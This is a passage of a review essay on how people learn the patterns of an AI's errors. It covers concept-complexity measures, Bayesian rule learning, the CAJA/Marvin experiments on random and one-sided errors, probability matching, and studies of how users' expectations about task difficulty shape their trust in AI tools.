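*A note on the complexity of Boolean concepts* used a more effective method for shortening formulas and found that some of Feldman's were longer than necessary. With the shorter formulas, Boolean complexity no longer predicts the order of difficulty in the 1961 results, which Feldman had matched exactly.

Goodwin and Johnson-Laird list the corrected lengths for Types I to VI as 1, 4, 4, 5, 6 and 10. Feldman had counted six literals for Type III, but "red and square, or small and circle" has only four. The formula for red squares and blue circles also has four, yet people find it easier than Type III. With the corrected counts, Types III, IV and V differ in length, although people find them about equally hard.

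There is also no obvious reason to allow only "and", "or" and "not". In everyday speech, "or else" often means one or the other but not both. If "or else" is allowed as a basic term, "red or else square" describes red circles and blue squares with two literals instead of four. The Type VI rule becomes "small or else red or else circular", which has three literals instead of ten. It would be shorter than the rule for red squares and small circles, which still needs four, even though people find Type VI hardest. We therefore need to know which terms people think in to predict which rules they will find hard.

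In *The Logical Primitives of Thought*, Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman (2016) used how easily people learn concepts to infer which logical terms are basic in their thinking. If "or else" is a basic term, people should find "red or else square" about as easy to learn as "red or square". If they find it harder, "or else" is probably not basic for them. Each possible set of basic terms makes some concepts shorter to express than others, and so predicts which concepts people will learn quickly and what mistakes they will make while learning.

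They taught people more than 100 concepts and compared the results with the predictions of many such sets. People's answers best fitted a language with more logical terms than it strictly needs. This language also had words like "all" and "some" for objects, as in "there is another object of the same shape", but not for features. *Quantification and the language of thought* had earlier proposed a similar difference, that people generalise about objects more readily than about features, and supported it with an experiment modelled on Shepard's.

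The model of learning behind this work is Bayesian. It starts from the assumption that short rules are more probable than long ones, and updates the probabilities as examples come in:

P(rule | examples) ∝ P(rule) × P(examples | rule)

P(rule) is larger for shorter rules, and P(examples | rule) is larger for rules that fit what the person has seen. Goodman, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2008) used a model of this kind to explain both the classic results on difficulty and how people classify new objects when they are unsure of the rule. Piantadosi and colleagues added a limited memory, so older examples gradually lose influence.

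A Bayesian model applied to CAJA describes a player who considers several failure rules at once and slowly shifts towards the right one. Fading memory might also explain why the worker in the published example accepted Marvin's label for a small red circle long after she had learned to override Marvin on such objects. But a preference for short rules fits the beginning of her game less well, because she started with the narrow rule "small red circles" when shorter ones such as "red circles" were available.

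Goodman and colleagues assumed that people build rules in disjunctive normal form, which Bansal and colleagues also chose for error boundaries. Piantadosi and colleagues call that assumption a psychological hypothesis, since people might combine conditions in other ways.

### Do people look for short formulas at all?

Goodwin and Johnson-Laird doubt that people learn simpler rules more easily. In an experiment they describe, participants learned which positions of three switches would turn on a light, and then explained the rule in their own words. Only 2% of the explanations were the shortest possible formulas. Many used ideas that "and", "or" and "not" don't express directly, such as two switches being "in the same position". One participant in a second experiment wrote that the light came on when the switches were all on or all off. The concept was easy for someone who saw it this way,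 although every theory in the review predicts that it will be difficult.

In their own theory, people remember a concept as a list of possibilities, and a longer list makes the concept harder to learn. (They call the possibilities "mental models", in a narrower sense than the user's picture of an AI.) People shorten the list by dropping features that make no difference. If Marvin fails on both small and large red squares, size doesn't matter and the two possibilities merge into "red squares". This reduces Shepard's six types to lists of 1, 2, 2, 3, 3 and 4 possibilities.

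The number of possibilities explained 57% of the variation in Feldman's data. A later theory of Feldman's explained about 50%, and a measure based on the similarity among a concept's members explained about 42%. This is only weak evidence for Goodwin and Johnson-Laird's theory, because they were assessing it themselves and its lead is small. The number of possibilities is also the same for Types II and III, as are the values from the corrected formulas, although people find Type II easier. In a joint analysis, the number of possibilities and Feldman's later measure each explained some variation that the other did not.

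Counting possibilities fits the CAJA results better than counting literals. A single conjunction is one possibility no matter how many literals it has, whereas a rule with two conjunctions usually needs two. This would explain why workers did worse when the rule had a second conjunction but not when a conjunction was longer. Workers in fact did better with a longer conjunction, which counting possibilities would not explain alone. A player who only memorised objects would also do better with a longer conjunction.

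A version of CAJA that used Shepard's six types as failure rules, with Marvin failing equally often under each, could help to distinguish these explanations. Workers who only memorised objects would earn about the same under all six rules, while those who listed possibilities would earn most when Marvin failed on red objects and least under the Type VI rule.

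## What changes when the AI fails only some of the time?

In the comparisons of short and long rules, Marvin failed on every object that satisfied the failure rule and on no others. Bansal and colleagues also tested versions of Marvin whose failures depended partly on chance. Workers still improved when Marvin was right about some objects that satisfied the rule, but they hardly improved when it also sometimes failed on objects that didn't. The researchers advise developers to make errors less random, but it isn't clear why these workers did badly. They may have been unable to find the rule or had too little to gain from using it.

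### Four versions of Marvin

Call the objects outside the failure rule "safe" and those it covers "risky". Each version of Marvin had its own pair of error probabilities, one for safe objects and one for risky ones. The paper doesn't give the share of risky objects. If 20 in every 100 were risky, Marvin would on average make these mistakes:

| P(err) for safe and risky objects | Errors on 80 safe objects | Errors on 20 risky objects |
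|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 0 | 20 |
| (0, 0.85) | 0 | 17 |
| (0, 0.7) | 0 | 14 |
| (0.15, 0.85) | 12 | 17 |

In the top three rows, errors are one-sided. Bansal and colleagues plotted the percentage of workers who made the correct decision in each round. Under these three versions, it rose during the game and reached 100%. Under the two-sided version, it stayed close to 50%, with an almost flat trend line. Bansal reports a similar pattern from the study of AI updates, where team performance fell as errors became more random and fell much further when they were two-sided.

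Even when errors were one-sided, at (0, 0.7), Bansal and colleagues saw clearly more rounds in which Marvin was right but fewer than half of the workers trusted it. They concluded that randomness makes it hard for people to trust Marvin and to learn where it fails.

### Which decisions count as correct?

When Marvin's failures follow the rule exactly, a worker who knows the rule can always choose the action that turns out best. When the failures are partly random, her best choice can turn out worse than the alternative. Suppose Marvin errs on 70% of small circles and on nothing else. A worker who knows this sees a small circle and presses compute. If Marvin turns out to have been right, she still made the best decision she could, although accepting would have earned her 4 cents.

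The researchers define optimal play as that of an oracle with access to Marvin's true error boundary. This could mean an oracle that knows the rule, or one that knows in advance whether Marvin will be right about each object. They seem to have judged decisions by the outcome, because they treat a low percentage in a round where Marvin was right as a lack of trust. That makes sense only if accepting was the correct decision in every such round. The percentage reached 100%, but individual rounds could do so under either definition.

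If they did judge by the outcome, the low trust at (0, 0.7) could be a sign of learning. Of 20 risky objects, Marvin labels six correctly at (0, 0.7), three at (0, 0.85) and none at (0, 1). A worker who has learned the rule overrides Marvin on all 20, including the six it gets right. So a group that had learned perfectly would produce more rounds in which Marvin was right but most workers overrode it, which is the pattern that worried the researchers. Low trust on safe objects would be a problem, since Marvin never errs on them in this condition. To find out which it was, the researchers would have to report results for risky and safe objects separately.

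The two-sided result is bad under either definition. A worker who knows the rule makes 100% of her decisions correctly if we judge by the rule, and 85% if we judge by the outcome. Someone who accepts every label gets 80% and 71% by the same two measures. For the average to fall to 50%, workers must have overridden Marvin on between 38% and 63% of safe objects. They might each have pressed compute about half the time, whatever the object, or half of them might have always pressed compute while the other half always accepted. The average would be the same, but only the workers who always accepted would lose much money.

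### How much a single failure reveals

With one-sided errors, Marvin fails only on risky objects (those the rule covers), so a failure proves that an object is risky. A success is weaker evidence that it is safe. At (0, 0.85), Marvin labels every safe object correctly but only 15% of risky ones, so a success divides the odds that the object is risky by about 6.7. At (0, 0.7), it divides them by about 3.3.

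With two-sided errors, neither result proves anything. At (0.15, 0.85), a failure multiplies the odds that the object is risky by

0.85 / 0.15 ≈ 5.7

and a success divides them by the same amount. Suppose a player thinks there is a 20% chance that large blue squares are risky. After seeing Marvin fail on one, she should raise this to about 59%. If Marvin then gets the next large blue square right, she is back at 20%, and two rounds of evidence have told her nothing.

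To see how much this slows learning, imagine a player with a perfect memory who knows the two probabilities. She has narrowed the rule down to "small and circle", which is correct, and "small and red", and considers them equally likely. Only small blue circles and small red squares can help her decide, because the two rules agree about everything else. If the objects have three features and all eight kinds are equally common, she sees one of these two kinds in a quarter of rounds. On average, she needs this many rounds to reach odds of at least 100 to 1 in favour of the correct rule:

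| P(err) for safe and risky objects | Average rounds needed |
|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 4 |
| (0, 0.85) | 8 |
| (0, 0.7) | 10 |
| (0.15, 0.85) | 17 |

With two-sided errors, she takes about four times as long as with no randomness, and about twice as long as with one-sided errors. But 17 rounds is still a small part of a 100-round game. Ruling out all the other two-condition rules would take somewhat longer, but she would normally have plenty of rounds left. So even with two-sided errors, the feedback probably contained enough information to find a simple rule.

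Real workers had a harder job because they knew how accurate Marvin was but weren't told whether its errors were one-sided. They therefore couldn't treat a failure as proof that an object was risky. Two-sided errors also often mislead a worker who looks for a rule that explains every failure. In the example with 20 risky objects, 12 of Marvin's 29 mistakes in 100 rounds are on safe objects.

Someone who abandons a rule at its first exception would do especially badly. With two-sided errors, 15% of rounds contradict the true rule because Marvin fails on a safe object or succeeds on a risky one, so she would keep the rule for only about seven rounds on average. She would keep it for about 17 rounds at (0, 0.7), where exceptions occur in 6% of rounds, and for about 33 at (0, 0.85).

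### Too hard to learn, or not worth learning?

The two-sided version also gave workers less reason to learn. With CAJA's payoffs, accepting is profitable only if Marvin is right more than 80% of the time. On safe objects in the two-sided condition, it is right 85% of the time, which is barely enough:

0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1 cent per round

The table shows the average result of accepting, and the most a player who knows the rule can expect to earn if 20 of the 100 objects are risky.

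| P(err) for safe and risky objects | Accepting on a safe object | Accepting on a risky object | Best expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | +4 cents | −16 cents | $3.20 |
| (0, 0.85) | +4 cents | −13 cents | $3.20 |
| (0, 0.7) | +4 cents | −10 cents | $3.20 |
| (0.15, 0.85) | +1 cent | −13 cents | $0.80 |

Always pressing compute costs a worker $3.20 over the game compared with perfect play when the errors are one-sided, but only 80 cents when they are two-sided.

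The payoffs also make caution more sensible for a worker who is unsure. In the two-sided condition, she gains 1 cent by accepting if the object is safe and loses 13 if it is risky, so she should accept only if the chance that it is risky is below 1 in 14, or about 7%. At (0, 0.85), the threshold is 24%. A worker who has partly learned the two-sided rule and still overrides Marvin on most objects may be making good use of what she knows, but in the plot she looks the same as a worker who has learned nothing.

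Two-sided errors also make luck matter more. A player who follows the true rule in the example earns exactly $3.20 when errors are one-sided, but when they are two-sided, her score depends on how many of the 80 safe objects Marvin gets wrong. Marvin has about a one in seven chance of getting at least 16 wrong, which leaves her with no profit. Because the researchers discarded the lowest-scoring quarter of workers, they may have removed some who knew the rule but were unlucky.

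All these figures hold only if the share of risky objects stayed the same. If the researchers instead kept Marvin 80% accurate, only about seven objects in 100 could be risky in the two-sided condition. Marvin would then make 14 of its 20 mistakes on safe objects, and workers would see only about six failures that fitted the rule. The rule would be much harder to find, and perfect play would still earn only 93 cents. Either way, workers faced a harder problem and a smaller reward.

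An experimenter could separate these explanations by paying workers more for accepting correct advice. If they earned 7.5 cents instead of 4 for accepting a correct label in the two-sided condition, accepting would gain them an average of about 4 cents on safe objects and lose them about 12.5 on risky ones, almost the same as at (0, 0.85). If correct decisions stayed near 50%, weak incentives could not be the main reason. The experimenter could also ask workers to state the rule, as in the study of updates. Workers who can state it but still press compute have learned where Marvin fails and decided that accepting its advice isn't worth the risk.

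### Dividing by the best possible score

Bansal's correction for the lower maximum works better for some worker mistakes than for others. If a worker needlessly overrides Marvin on 20 of the 80 safe objects, she loses a quarter of the maximum at both (0, 0.85) and (0.15, 0.85), so her adjusted score is 75% either way. But if she accepts Marvin's label on four of the 20 risky objects, she loses an average of 52 cents in both conditions, and her adjusted score is 84% at (0, 0.85) but only 35% at (0.15, 0.85), although she understands both versions of Marvin equally well. Some of the steep fall in performance with two-sided errors could therefore come from dividing the same loss by a smaller maximum.

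Workers' relative scores also depend on which strategy is treated as the best. An oracle that knew every failure in advance would accept 71 correct labels in the two-sided game and earn $2.84. A worker who knew the rule perfectly would average only 28% of that. Dividing by the score of a player who knows only the rule is fairer, because nobody can predict chance failures. Adjusting scores afterwards cannot make up for the incentive that workers lacked during the game.

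### Predicting outcomes that are partly random

Psychologists have long studied how people make predictions when even the best ones sometimes fail. In one simple task, participants repeatedly predict which of two lights will come on. Suppose the green light comes on in 70% of trials and the blue light in 30%, in random order. The best strategy, called maximising, is to predict green every time. According to *Exploration and recency as the main proximate causes of probability matching*, people rarely do this. They tend instead to choose each option about as often as it is correct, which is called probability matching. *Probability Matching as a Computational Strategy Used in Perception* gives the cost for these two lights. Maximising is right 70% of the time, while matching is right only 58% of the time:

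0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58

In CAJA, a user who knew all of Marvin's probabilities could still earn less than the maximum by matching them. At (0.15, 0.85), she would override Marvin on 15% of safe objects and accept its label on 15% of risky ones, earning 29 cents on average instead of 80. At (0, 0.85), she would earn $2.81 instead of $3.20. Matching therefore reduces her earnings by about a tenth of the maximum when errors are one-sided and by almost two-thirds when they are two-sided. But she would still follow the rule in 85% of her decisions, so matching can't explain an average near 50% on its own.

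One proposed explanation for matching is that people look for patterns in random sequences, a habit that is often useful because truly random sequences and fixed probabilities are rare in everyday life. *Probability matching is not the default decision making strategy* cites evidence that people who match when there is no pattern are more accurate than others when there is one. A CAJA worker with this habit would benefit from looking for a rule in the (0, 1) game, but in the two-sided game she would also try to explain Marvin's 12 random mistakes on safe objects.

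The reinforcement learning analysis in *Exploration and recency* points instead to two other causes. People keep trying the less successful option, and they give recent results too much weight. The second tendency can produce matching even when people aren't looking for patterns. For example, a worker might trust Marvin on an object if it was right about the last identical one. At (0.15, 0.85), she would override it on 15% of safe objects and accept its label on 15% of risky ones, as would someone who was matching.

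### Learning to ignore some errors

A player who has found the right rule does better if she stops reacting to exceptions. Psychologists call this feedback discounting. Sewell, Warren and colleagues (2018), in *Feedback Discounting in Probabilistic Categorization*, tested whether people do it.

Their participants saw circles with a line at one of four angles and sorted them into categories A and B. The correct answer was A in 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of trials, depending on the angle. For about half the participants, these probabilities were reversed. Everyone completed 720 trials with feedback, and the researchers told them in advance that perfect performance was impossible. Of the 40 participants, nine had unusable brain recordings and two did no better than chance, which left 29. Maximising would give the correct answer in 70% of trials, and matching in 60%.

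Sewell and colleagues fitted two versions of a learning model to each person's choices. In both, a surprising result changes the person's expectations by an amount that depends on a learning rate. In one version the learning rate stays constant, and in the other it is multiplied on trial n by

1 / (1 + ρn)

where ρ is a number that sets how quickly the person stops responding to feedback. If ρ is 0.01, for example, the learning rate has halved by trial 100. The version with discounting gave a significantly better fit for 11 of the 29 participants. These 11 came close to maximising, while the other 18 roughly matched the probabilities.

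This doesn't clearly show that discounting causes better performance, because the researchers sorted people into groups by their choices, and someone who quickly settles on the best answer for each angle will look like a person who has stopped learning from feedback. The brain recordings are more independent of those choices. About 200 to 400 milliseconds after negative feedback, the electrical activity measured at the scalp usually dips. This dip shrank gradually during learning in people who did not discount, but practically disappeared in those who did. People who discounted seem to have paid less attention to feedback, which is consistent with the model.

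As a group, participants learned to respond differently to the four angles, although every angle sometimes belonged to each category. People can therefore learn from two-sided noise, at least with enough practice. Sewell's participants saw each angle 180 times, whereas workers in a 100-round game with eight kinds of object see each kind about 12 times on average. Sewell's participants also knew that some errors were unavoidable. The line in CAJA may be flat partly because 100 rounds were too few, and adding rounds would be an easy way to test this. But even after 720 trials, most of Sewell's participants were far from the best strategy.

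Ignoring errors makes it harder to adapt when the situation changes. Sewell and colleagues describe a 1983 experiment by Edgell in which combinations of cues became useful only after 40 to 200 trials. Participants used these combinations less than people for whom they were useful from the start. Discounting errors is a more likely explanation than having already learned to rely on other cues, because Edgell and Morrissey found the same effect in 1987 when none of the earlier cues had been useful. Craig and colleagues (2011) reversed the probabilities partway through, so that an item that had been in category A 80% of the time was now in category B that often. Models that included discounting fitted people's choices better.

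Similarly, a doctor who has learned to dismiss an AI's occasional failures on elderly patients may be slow to notice when those failures become common. People's expectations also seem to matter. Sewell and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Schiffer and colleagues, who told participants that a change in the rules was either likely or unlikely. The dip after feedback was smaller in people who expected no change, although the task was identical up to that point.

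Random results can also make it harder to learn which information is useful. Wang, Christie and colleagues (2016), in *Global Cue Inconsistency Diminishes Learning of Cue Validity*, had 107 participants choose one of three cues and use it to predict an outcome. Only one cue gave valid information, and people were worse at learning which one when the cues were inconsistent. In CAJA, a worker has to learn that size and shape matter and colour doesn't. If Marvin makes random errors on every kind of object, each feature will sometimes seem important by chance.

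But Little and Lewandowsky's *Better Learning With More Error* found that some randomness can help. Many categories have correlated features, yet earlier experiments had found almost no sign that people notice these correlations while learning a category. A common explanation is that people look for a simple rule and ignore everything else. In this study, people became more sensitive to correlated features when the feedback was partly random. Frequent errors may discourage people from settling on a simple rule too soon. That could help users if an AI's failures depend on several features together, but it would hinder them if the failures follow a simple rule such as "small and circle".

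### Regular and irregular failures in other tasks

The closest comparison outside CAJA is the restaurant review experiment by Schuff and colleagues, in which random noise made people worse at predicting a program's answers. The experiment supports the general finding that irregular behaviour is harder to anticipate, and it used real sentences instead of coloured shapes. But the participants didn't have to decide when to rely on the program.

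In many tasks, the probability of failure rises gradually, whereas in CAJA it jumps sharply at the edge of the rule. *Transparent systems, opaque results* describes an experiment in which participants steered a ship to avoid colliding with another and received automated advice. The researchers sorted the trials into three levels of difficulty, based on how closely the ships would pass if the participant did nothing. The closer the ships would pass, the harder it was to tell which way to turn. The researchers made the automation err more often on harder trials because they considered this realistic.

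Such errors can follow a useful pattern even when they are two-sided. Suppose the automation is wrong in 10% of easy trials and 30% of hard ones. A failure then multiplies the odds that the trial was hard by only three, compared with a factor of 5.7 in the two-sided CAJA condition. A person would learn this pattern slowly from failures alone. But someone steering the ship can see that two ships will pass close to each other, and may be more careful even before seeing the automation fail.

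The overall number of errors can also affect how much people rely on an AI. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), 577 participants watched an AI tool turn written prompts into diagrams. The researchers randomly assigned them to see errors in 10%, 30% or 50% of the diagrams, on either the easy or the hard tasks. Participants who had seen more errors were then willing to pay less to use the tool.

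The conditions compared in CAJA may also have differed in how often the AI was wrong. If 20 of 100 objects were risky in every condition, Marvin made 20 mistakes in the fully regular game and 29 in the two-sided one. Workers may have overridden it more often simply because it made more mistakes. The diagram study proposes a follow-up that varies how easy the error pattern is to learn. The follow-up could keep the error rate at 30% and show one group errors on every prompt of a certain kind, and another group the same number of errors scattered at random. Any difference in what the groups would pay would then come from the pattern.

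## Does it help if the AI fails where people expect it to?

Players of the CAJA game had no reason to expect Marvin to fail on small circles more than on large squares. Users of real systems often have expectations before they see any errors, mainly that an AI will struggle with whatever people find hard. Users with this expectation may learn the rule "it fails on complex cases" much sooner than "it fails on simple cases", even though the two rules are equally short, with one literal each.

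### What people expect at the start

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, measured these expectations with 414 multiple-choice problems from international school maths tests. They defined a problem's difficulty as the percentage of people who got it wrong. They paid 911 participants for accurate estimates of the chance that ChatGPT had solved particular problems. Another 222 participants estimated this chance for a randomly chosen person.

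Participants gave ChatGPT about a 90% chance of solving the easiest problems and a 65% chance of solving the hardest. They gave a random person 85% and 30%. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT, now long out of date, actually solved about 82% of the problems and failed at about the same rate on easy and hard ones. Participants therefore overestimated it on easy problems and underestimated it on hard ones.

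Participants' estimates fell about half as steeply with difficulty for ChatGPT as for a person. This could mean that people rely less on how hard a problem is for humans when they judge an AI, but participants also thought ChatGPT was better at maths in general, which could explain the difference. When Dreyfuss and Raux looked only at the participants who were most optimistic about other people, the two slopes were almost the same.

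Many participants expected no errors. Of the estimates for ChatGPT, 43% were exactly 100%, compared with 14% of those for a person. According to *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, people often underestimate imperfect but useful automation, possibly because they have a "perfect automation" schema, meaning they expect it to perform flawlessly.

In the Bayesian model of concept learning, a user's expectations about where the AI fails change P(rule), a rule's starting probability. Suppose a user considers "fails on complex cases" 16 times as likely as "fails on simple cases", and the AI's errors are as noisy as in CAJA's two-sided condition. Each failure that fits only one of the rules then multiplies the odds in favour of that rule by 5.7. If the expected rule is true, she needs two such failures in a row to reach odds of at least 100 to 1 in its favour. If the unexpected rule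 is true, she needs five. Someone with no expectation either way needs three. So a perfect reasoner with a wrong expectation should need only a few extra observations.

### An aid that misses easy targets

In 2006, Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson tested how people react when automation fails on easy cases. Participants had to detect targets with the help of an imperfect automated aid. In one experiment, the aid missed targets either on easy trials or on difficult ones. In another, it erred either on difficult trials alone or on both easy and difficult trials, and the researchers also varied whether its errors were misses or false alarms.

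In both experiments, participants whose aid made errors on easy trials trusted it less and disagreed with it more on difficult trials. They also began to report targets on weaker evidence and performed worse overall. Misses and false alarms had similar effects.

The experiment with misses alone is more informative. An aid that misses only easy targets gives good advice on difficult trials, where people need help. Participants who distrusted it on those trials had what Bansal and colleagues call an over-general mental model, because they expected it to fail in cases it got right. In the other experiment, the comparison isolates the effect of easy errors only if both aids made the same number of errors overall.

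Where an AI fails may matter partly because people notice some errors more than others. *Learning From the Slips of Others* argues that errors are more noticeable when operators could easily do the task themselves, and that more noticeable errors do more damage to trust.

### A tool that fails on simple diagrams

The diagram study, *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, tested a similar question with a generative tool and found a different answer. Participants first watched the tool attempt ten diagrams with three to seven boxes, half of which included a complication such as a fork. In each group, the tool failed on one, three or five diagrams, which were either the simplest or the most complex. To make the pattern easier to notice, the researchers showed the diagrams roughly in order of difficulty, from easiest to hardest or the reverse. Participants guessed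 each result in advance and later saw a summary that included the error rate.

They then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents whenever it succeeded. A computer drew a random price for each diagram. Participants who bid at least that much used the tool and paid the random price rather than their bid. People who care only about their expected earnings therefore do best to bid exactly what the chance is worth to them, so someone who thinks the tool has a 60% chance of success should bid 30 cents.

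The table compares the mean bids with what participants would have bid if they had expected the tool to succeed as often as it had in the demonstration.

| Errors in ten diagrams | Bid that matches the demonstration | Mean bid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.45 | $0.27 |
| 3 | $0.35 | $0.24 |
| 5 | $0.25 | $0.21 |

Bids fell significantly at each step, but by much less than the tool's record would justify. Participants had to write the prompts for the new diagrams themselves, so they may have doubted their own skill as well as the tool's.

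The researchers had predicted that errors on simple diagrams would lower bids further by making the tool seem less predictable. Mean bids were $0.23 after easy-task errors and $0.25 after hard-task errors, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.16). There was also no sign that difficulty mattered more when participants had seen several errors.

This result doesn't rule out a modest effect. The estimated difference was about 1 cent before rounding, with a standard error of about 1 cent, so the true difference could plausibly be as large as 3 cents, about as much as bids fell when the AI made two more errors. The researchers chose the sample size to detect a difference of about 5 cents.

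They also tested whether easy-task errors were at least as damaging as two additional hard-task errors, with a tolerance of 5 cents. One of the two comparisons supported this, but two additional errors lowered bids by only 2 or 3 cents, so the claim would be true within that tolerance even if difficulty made no difference.

A mean bid also can't show whether participants learned where the tool fails. Suppose one participant learns that it fails on the simpler half of the diagrams, and another learns that it fails on the more complex half. Each should bid almost 50 cents on one kind of diagram and nothing on the other. If the new diagrams are evenly split between the two kinds, both participants' bids will average about 25 cents, although they learned opposite rules. To detect this learning, the researchers would have to compare bids on simple and complex diagrams within each condition.

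### Why the two results differ

The experiments differed in how visible the errors were. People looking for a target can see when an aid misses an obvious one, but may not notice when it misses one that is hard to see. Unless the experimenter points out every error, participants will therefore notice more failures if the aid fails on easy trials. In the diagram experiment, participants saw every result and the overall error rate, so easy and hard errors were about equally visible. Some of the distrust in the 2006 experiment may therefore have come from noticing more errors rather than from surprise at where they occurred.

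Participants also had different alternatives to the automation in the two tasks. In the target task, they could look for the target themselves, and an aid that misses an obvious target looks worse than the person using it. In the diagram task, they could earn the reward only through the tool, so it didn't matter whether they could have drawn the diagram themselves. *Transparent systems, opaque results* describes how, when people do have an alternative, difficulty may lead them to depend on automation more, because the task is hard for them, or less, because they see the automation make more errors.

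The studies also used different measures. The 2006 study measured trust and disagreement on difficult trials, where a spillover from easy errors would appear. The main comparison in the diagram study averaged bids over diagrams of all kinds. Its participants also answered general questions before and after the task, such as whether AI makes them more productive. Their answers became less favourable after easy-task errors than after hard-task errors, but the difference was significant only in a one-sided test (p = 0.036). A two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.07.

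Familiarity with AI may also matter. Among participants who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI, those who had seen five errors on simple diagrams bid significantly less than those who had seen five on complex ones. They also bid 9 cents less than people who followed AI more closely and had seen the same errors. The analysis was exploratory, but the result remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Few people in 2006 would have read about computers that fail at simple things and succeed at hard ones, but this was a familiar fact about AI by 2026, so an error on a simple task may surprise fewer people.

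Dreyfuss and Raux's results suggest how large an effect to expect. Their participants estimated ChatGPT's chance of solving a hard problem, saw how it had done on a different problem, and then revised their estimate. A failure lowered estimates more if that problem was easy for people, and a success raised them more if it was hard. Their regression implies that failing one of the easy problems instead of one of the hard ones lowered the estimate by about 5 more percentage points. With a 50-cent reward, a fall of 5 points in the perceived chance of success should lower a bid by 2.5 cents. The results of the diagram experiment are compatible with a difference of that size, so easy errors may still lower bids somewhat more there.

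### Alignment and clarity

The researchers explain the diagram experiment's result by distinguishing two influences on how people react to an AI's uneven abilities. Alignment is how well those abilities match what the user already expects. Clarity is how certain the user is about what the AI can and can't do.

Alignment makes clarity easier, because a user whose expectations are correct can generalise from fewer examples. But people can also become certain about a tool that doesn't match their expectations, through long experience or because its pattern of failures is obvious. A tool doesn't have to resemble a person to be aligned. A calculator is far better than people at arithmetic and can't hold a conversation, but users know what to expect from it.

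Parsimony is a property of the failure rule that can help produce clarity, which is the user's state of mind. A short rule helps only if users notice the features it mentions and consider the rule as a possibility. Alignment affects whether they consider it. In Bayesian terms, parsimony and alignment can both increase the rule's prior probability, P(rule), but a short rule that nobody would think of may still start with a low one.

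The diagram experiment varied alignment but kept parsimony nearly constant, because "fails on the simplest diagrams" and "fails on the most complex diagrams" are equally short rules about the same visible feature. The researchers expected participants to notice both patterns about equally easily, and the ordering of the diagrams helped with both. They wanted to test whether a counterintuitive pattern reduces reliance, so they included no condition in which the pattern was hard to see.

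The researchers propose a follow-up in which the pattern could be harder to notice, such as failures on diagrams whose labels contain unusual characters, and some participants could receive an explanation of it. They expect an obscure pattern to reduce reliance more than a counterintuitive one. If they are right, developers should worry more about whether users can find the pattern than about whether it matches users' intuitions.

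### Generalising from one answer to another

An expectation about difficulty is one case of a broader habit. People see an AI answer one question and draw conclusions about others. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call this the human generalisation function, and write it as

b(x | x′, f)

This is a person's belief that model f will answer question x correctly after seeing its answer to question x′.

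They collected 18,972 examples, using questions from 79 tasks in subjects such as law, mathematics and literature. In each example, a participant estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly. The participant then saw the model's answer to another question and could revise the estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimates, so the researchers trained a model to find pairs that would change them and used more of those pairs.

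People's revisions followed a pattern that a fairly small language model could learn. Given two pairs of questions, one that changed beliefs and one that didn't, the model ranked the first as more likely to change beliefs about 81% of the time. On average, it predicted a 46% chance that people would revise their belief after a wrong answer and a 32% chance after a right one. Both probabilities may be too high, because the training examples included so many pairs chosen to change beliefs, but the difference between them matches the pattern in people's answers.

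One of their examples resembles the 2006 finding. If a model answers a basic question about colour correctly, people are unlikely to change their view of how it will do on a complex chemistry question, because they expected the correct answer. They are more likely to change their view if the model gets the colour question wrong, even though the two subjects are far apart.

These generalisations can make a better model less useful. Vafa and colleagues imagine two models that answer every arithmetic question correctly. The weaker model can do nothing else, while the stronger one can also do multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus, which students normally learn first. Users may correctly limit the weaker model to arithmetic but trust the stronger one with all of mathematics, and so get wrong answers to their single-variable calculus questions.

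Vafa and colleagues also compared eight models with people's predicted beliefs. GPT-4 matched those beliefs best when users needed only 50% confidence to rely on a model, but worst when they needed 99%, though all eight scored similarly. These models are now outdated, and the researchers calculated the results from predicted beliefs instead of observing people's decisions.

Dreyfuss and Raux studied real decisions with Dewey, a chatbot that answers parents' questions and sometimes misunderstands them. They showed two groups, totaling 905 current or expecting parents, some of its failures. The answers were equally useless in both groups, but one group saw answers that were closer to what a person might have said. For example, if someone asks which brand of car seat to buy, advice on where to install the seat is closer to a human answer than advice on brands of baby food.

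Parents lost more trust in the chatbot, Dewey, after the stranger errors. When the researchers offered a link to either Dewey or a set of parenting articles, 39% of the parents who saw these errors chose Dewey, compared with 49% of the other group. Later, 1.3% of them used it, compared with 3.3% of the other group, but that is only about six people compared with 15. Most of Dewey's answers were highly useful, so a strange error was weaker evidence against it than the same error would have been against a person.

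### Does experience correct the expectation?

Even repeated feedback does not fully correct people's beliefs about an AI. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023), 203 online workers answered 16 sets of 12 trivia questions about art history, video games, cities and maths. After each set, workers estimated their own score and the score of another person or an AI. The researchers chose AI systems that were about as accurate on each topic as the people they were compared with.

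Workers who received no feedback expected the AI to outscore them by 3.0 points and another person to outscore them by 0.8 points. The two-thirds of workers who saw the true scores after each set adjusted their expectations quickly over the first four to six sets and slowly after that. At the end, they still rated the more accurate AI systems about 0.6 points above equally accurate people.

To find out what abilities workers attributed to the AI, Kelly and colleagues used item response theory, a method from educational testing. It treats a score as a noisy result of the difference

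θ = a − d

where a is the ability of whoever answers and d is the difficulty of the questions. The researchers applied it to the estimated scores, so a became the ability that a worker believed the AI to have. A version with a separate ability for each topic fitted the estimates better than one with a single general ability. People therefore do learn something about where an AI is strong and weak.

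But workers believed that an AI's abilities in different topics were much more closely linked than another person's, although the real scores showed a similar pattern for both. After the first round with a less accurate AI, workers lowered their estimates for all four topics, even maths and video games, where their estimates had already been too low. By the fourth round, they still underestimated how much the AI's scores differed between topics. The 2006 participants overgeneralised in the same way when the aid's errors on easy trials made them distrust it on difficult ones.

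Workers relied less on their own performance when judging an AI than when judging another person. Those who thought they had done badly on a set of trivia questions also expected another person to do badly, but their expectations of the AI hardly changed. This seems to conflict with the maths results, in which estimates for ChatGPT clearly fell as the questions got harder. People may assume that a computer looks up the answers to trivia questions, which would make a question's difficulty for humans seem less relevant.

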